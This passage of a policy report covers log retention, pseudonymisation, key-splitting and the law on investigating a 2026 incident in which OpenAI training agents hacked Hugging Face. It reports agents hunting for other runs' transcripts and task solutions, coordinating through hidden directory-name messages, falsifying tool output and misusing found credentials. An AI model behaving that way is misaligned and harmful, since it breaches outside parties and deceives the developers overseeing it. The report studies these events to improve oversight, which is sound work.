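Misbehaving agents add outsiders' secrets to the records, such as the Hugging Face credentials on the July message board. METR also describes an agent that found email credentials in the Modal sandbox and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset. A copy of such a transcript may contain a working password.

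Prompts, scoring rules and run lengths can reveal unpublished methods. METR's public report omits details of the main model's training and of the container resets because OpenAI had them removed. OpenAI also guarded raw chains of thought, which a competitor could use to train its own model. METR's private report quoted more than 100 excerpts, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. A paraphrase can show that an agent knew it was breaking a rule, but readers have to trust METR's interpretation, and METR marked several phrases whose meaning it was unsure of.

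### Why agents might want the log

In July, the agents were looking for stored transcripts, among other things. METR had a model tag the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model tagged 89 as wanting task solutions or other agents' transcripts from a private dataset, though METR did not have time to check the tags closely. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that it might find earlier agents' hidden logs for its exact task, and that even failed attempts could contain new ideas.

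A lab's own archive would be a better source than Hugging Face. It holds earlier attempts at the same tasks, with the graders' verdicts. If the lab has linked its records with shared identifiers, the archive also shows how sandboxes, services and accounts connect. A human intruder would find the credentials and training methods in one place. Sandboxes should therefore be unable to read or change the archive.

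### Protections and what they cost

| Protection | What it does | What an investigation loses |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Removes a name, credential or passage | Links between entries that shared the removed text |
| Consistent pseudonyms | Replaces each name with the same code everywhere | Any meaning in the name itself |
| Separately held keys | Keeps the archive unreadable to the people and machines that store it | Time, and the records themselves if someone loses the key |
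| Several approvers | Requires, for example, two of three people to unlock the records | Time, especially at night |
| Logged queries | Records who searched for what | Very little, but the query log shows whom investigators suspect |
| Deletion that keeps the digest | Erases an entry but leaves proof that it existed | The content |

The difference between redaction and pseudonyms is clearest when an agent could have obtained a credential in two ways. In this invented example, Lee and Khan are users of an outside service:

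| Original entry | With pseudonyms | With redaction |
|---|---|---|
| Run 17 copies Lee's token into *note.txt* | Run 17 copies T1 into *note.txt* | Run 17 copies [credential] into *note.txt* |
| Run 42 reads *note.txt* | Run 42 reads *note.txt* | Run 42 reads *note.txt* |
| Run 42 finds Khan's token in a code repository | Run 42 finds T2 in a code repository | Run 42 finds [credential] in a code repository |
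| Run 42 logs in with Lee's token | Run 42 logs in with T1 | Run 42 logs in with [credential] |

Pseudonyms let an investigator trace the login to run 17's note without learning who Lee is, and whoever holds the key can translate T1 and warn Lee. If the records were redacted instead, the investigator couldn't tell whether the token came from the note or the repository, and so couldn't trace the login back to run 17.

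METR's public report contains a partial redaction that preserved the chain. The agent that started the message board called itself PHASEONE10841, and the one that later coordinated much of the work appears as PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI removed the second half of its name. Readers can still tell the two apart and follow the coordinator's assignments. They could not do so if OpenAI had replaced every name with "[agent]".

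A program can produce each pseudonym from the name and a secret key. If the program used only the name, anyone with a staff list could compute each employee's pseudonym and look for matches. All the logs have to use the same key. Changing it monthly would limit the damage from a leak, but an account active from May 12 to July 19 would then appear under three different pseudonyms.

Either method would destroy some evidence. OpenAI's agents wrote messages as directory names, so replacing those names with codes would erase the messages. Automatic redaction can also miss secrets that agents have encoded, as plain text searches did in Hugging Face's logs. The safest approach is to encrypt the original, give investigators a pseudonymised copy and unlock particular passages of the original when they need them.

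A lab can encrypt each run with its own key and have a separate team hold the keys. An intruder who copies the archive then can't read it, and destroying a run's key makes that run unreadable in every backup. If the tamper-evident log's digests cover the encrypted text, they still match after a key is destroyed, so the lab can delete personal data this way without making the rest of the log look altered.

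A lab can enforce approval by splitting a key among several people. In a method devised by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, the key is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each approver holds another point on the line:

*f*(*x*) = key + *ax*.

If the key is 7 and the slope *a* is 5, the three approvers hold *f*(1) = 12, *f*(2) = 17 and *f*(3) = 22. The first two can work out that the slope is 5 and subtract it from 12 to recover the key. One approver alone cannot, because lines with different keys pass through any single point. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime, so that a single point reveals nothing about the key.

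Requiring approval delays access. Suppose each of the three approvers independently has a 60% chance of responding within half an hour at night. At least two will respond in time about 65% of the time, and all three only about 22%. Responders to a severe alert therefore need emergency access to the records of the runs involved, with a review afterwards.

When models read the records, as they did for METR, nobody could approve each search separately. Approvers would have to agree on a dataset and a purpose, then check a sample of the logged queries later.

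### European rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data in training logs as well as in customer records. It requires a lab to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose (data minimisation) and to keep data that identifies people only as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation), but it sets no number of days. It recognises network security as a legitimate reason to process data, provided the processing is necessary and proportionate. A lab that has a written forensic purpose, deletes logs after a fixed period and suspends deletion after an alert is therefore in a much better position than one that keeps everything in case it is useful.

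The GDPR permits longer storage of personal data for scientific research if safeguards are in place. Pseudonymised records are still personal data for a lab that holds the key. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that such records may not be personal data for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. This ruling helps outside investigators, but transcripts contain so much free text that details in it may still identify people.

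The EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, be able to record events automatically. The companies that supply or use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Six months would have been long enough for the July case, but agents in a training cluster are not usually high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for systems with listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products.

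Article 55 of the act is more relevant to the July case. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and secure their models and infrastructure. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, these duties begin when a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI never did so with the model that did most of the work in that case.

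The act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that the act therefore does not cover such testing. One reasonable reply is that the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and the agents attacked real companies, although "real-world conditions" was probably meant for planned trials. Another is that Article 55 requires companies to address risks from a model's development, so duties for a marketed model such as GPT-5.6 Sol may also cover its training. The second reply is stronger for Sol than for the internal model.

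### American rules

*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) covers more of developers' internal work, linking safety to the care they take in both development and deployment. Every three months, companies must send the state an assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the text published by Counsel Stack.

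The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its incident categories involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. One category that could fit the July case covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. ExploitGym tested hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exception for tests may not apply. It is debatable whether the falsified tool output showed enough additional risk.

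New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident. As in California, the report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. Neither state's list includes logs.

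Early reports can also be wrong. A 72-hour deadline counted from the July 19 alert would have fallen on July 22, when OpenAI still thought the agents were mainly trying to obtain test solutions. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on August 3, almost two weeks before METR received its more complete transcripts. California lets companies amend a report but does not require them to. It also exempts these reports from public-records requests, so outsiders may never know what a company filed.

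The White House accord of September 29 covers training as well as deployment. It calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor and oversight by a board committee, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies have since agreed to hire auditors by December 31. The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing an audit. An auditor's contract with the company will probably determine which records it can read.

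| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it reach internal training? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | In force | Yes, where the records contain personal data that it covers |
| AI Act logging rules | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Usually not |
| AI Act, Article 55 | In force | Disputed, especially for models that never reach the market |
| SB 53 | In force | Yes, for qualifying incidents and risks from internal use |
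| RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Yes, for qualifying incidents with models developed in New York |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Yes |

None of these rules clearly requires a lab to keep the transcripts and host logs of an internal training run. State investigators can demand records from any stage of development, and The Next Web reports that 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents. But such a demand cannot recover anything the company has already deleted.

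### The terms METR and Redwood accepted

Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. OpenAI set the period they could examine, from June 26 to July 13. It said that a model first gained administrator access to the package store on the first date and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened on the second. The period excluded the weeks when agents learned to leave one another messages and the days when they took over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

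Six of the seven agreed questions resembled ones METR had proposed in July. OpenAI requested the seventh, about whether ExploitGym had contributed. The agreement left out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether agents would have done worse in other circumstances, how training had produced the behaviour, and how effective OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were.

The researchers could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. They asked for datasets, and OpenAI decided what to supply. OpenAI supplied much more on the later visits, but the researchers could not check details after leaving. In one case, METR could not confirm whether an agent had gone ahead with an experiment that would almost certainly ruin its own task.

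METR could describe the terms of its access in general, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The public report begins with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. This helps, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement. For example, they can't check its chart of container resets, because METR says it may have rounded the counts in a way it deliberately does not describe.

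These terms were looser than those for the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that METR (2026) published in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the whole post. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a further programme that OpenAI announced in November with METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations. The table compares METR's part in that programme with the July investigation and with the access that The Decoder reports METR had sought.

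| | METR's July proposal | Investigation in July and August | Assessment planned in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the models | All models involved | Not the main model | Relevant checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transcripts | Complete, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300, supplied by OpenAI | Training and evaluation runs |
| Similar behaviour in training | Searches of the training data | Out of scope | METR chooses what to search for within that run |
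| Staff | Interviews | Nine researchers, in some depth | Discussions with researchers, where an assessment needs them |

The November terms for Apollo, which tests models for deception, also limit redaction. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Apollo's six people will work at OpenAI for four months, far longer than METR's three people had in July. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

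### Compulsory or negotiated access

Jackson and Ford argue against relying on companies to invite investigators in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. They credit OpenAI with bringing in respected researchers, but object that a company with a financial interest in the outcome chose the investigators and what they saw. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, agrees that the public should not have to depend on companies to volunteer access. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to make companies publish agents' transcripts and what engineers asked the agents to do.

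One argument for negotiated access is that it can be faster and more cooperative than a legal order. METR was at OpenAI ten days after the July 19 alert, while OpenAI was still investigating, and OpenAI's staff explained how they had assembled the data. An order for a fixed set of documents might have produced only the first, incomplete set of transcripts. Companies that expect punishment may also record less or avoid looking for problems.

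METR writes that it knew a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. It stands by its findings, and nothing suggests they are false. But a drawback of voluntary access is that investigators who depend on future invitations have a reason to soften their wording.

Security and trade secrets are stronger arguments against publishing the records than against letting inspectors read them. Publishing every transcript, as Delangue proposes, could expose working attack methods, personal data and unpublished training techniques. An inspector could read the same material under a duty of confidentiality. California already allows only staff with a specific need to know to read companies' internal-use risk reports. A government copy of the full archive would still give attackers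 another target, so inspectors should work at the lab where possible and keep access until they finish their report.

Compulsory access also has problems. Jackson and Ford acknowledge that government control has many potential pitfalls, and that nobody agrees on how outside monitoring should work or how to enforce it. A regulator would also need people who can interpret millions of tokens of agents' reasoning, and many such people work for the companies or depend on them for access.

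A modest legal power would address much of the critics' concern. An outside body could order a lab to preserve records, set the dates an investigation covers and choose samples, while specialists on site did most of the reading. For example, it could pick 100 random requests from a package-store log and require the lab to produce the transcript behind each one. If 3% of the requests had no transcript, the chance of finding at least one gap would be

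1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The body would need to see only those 100 requests and their transcripts, so it could test whether the lab's records were complete without copying the archive.
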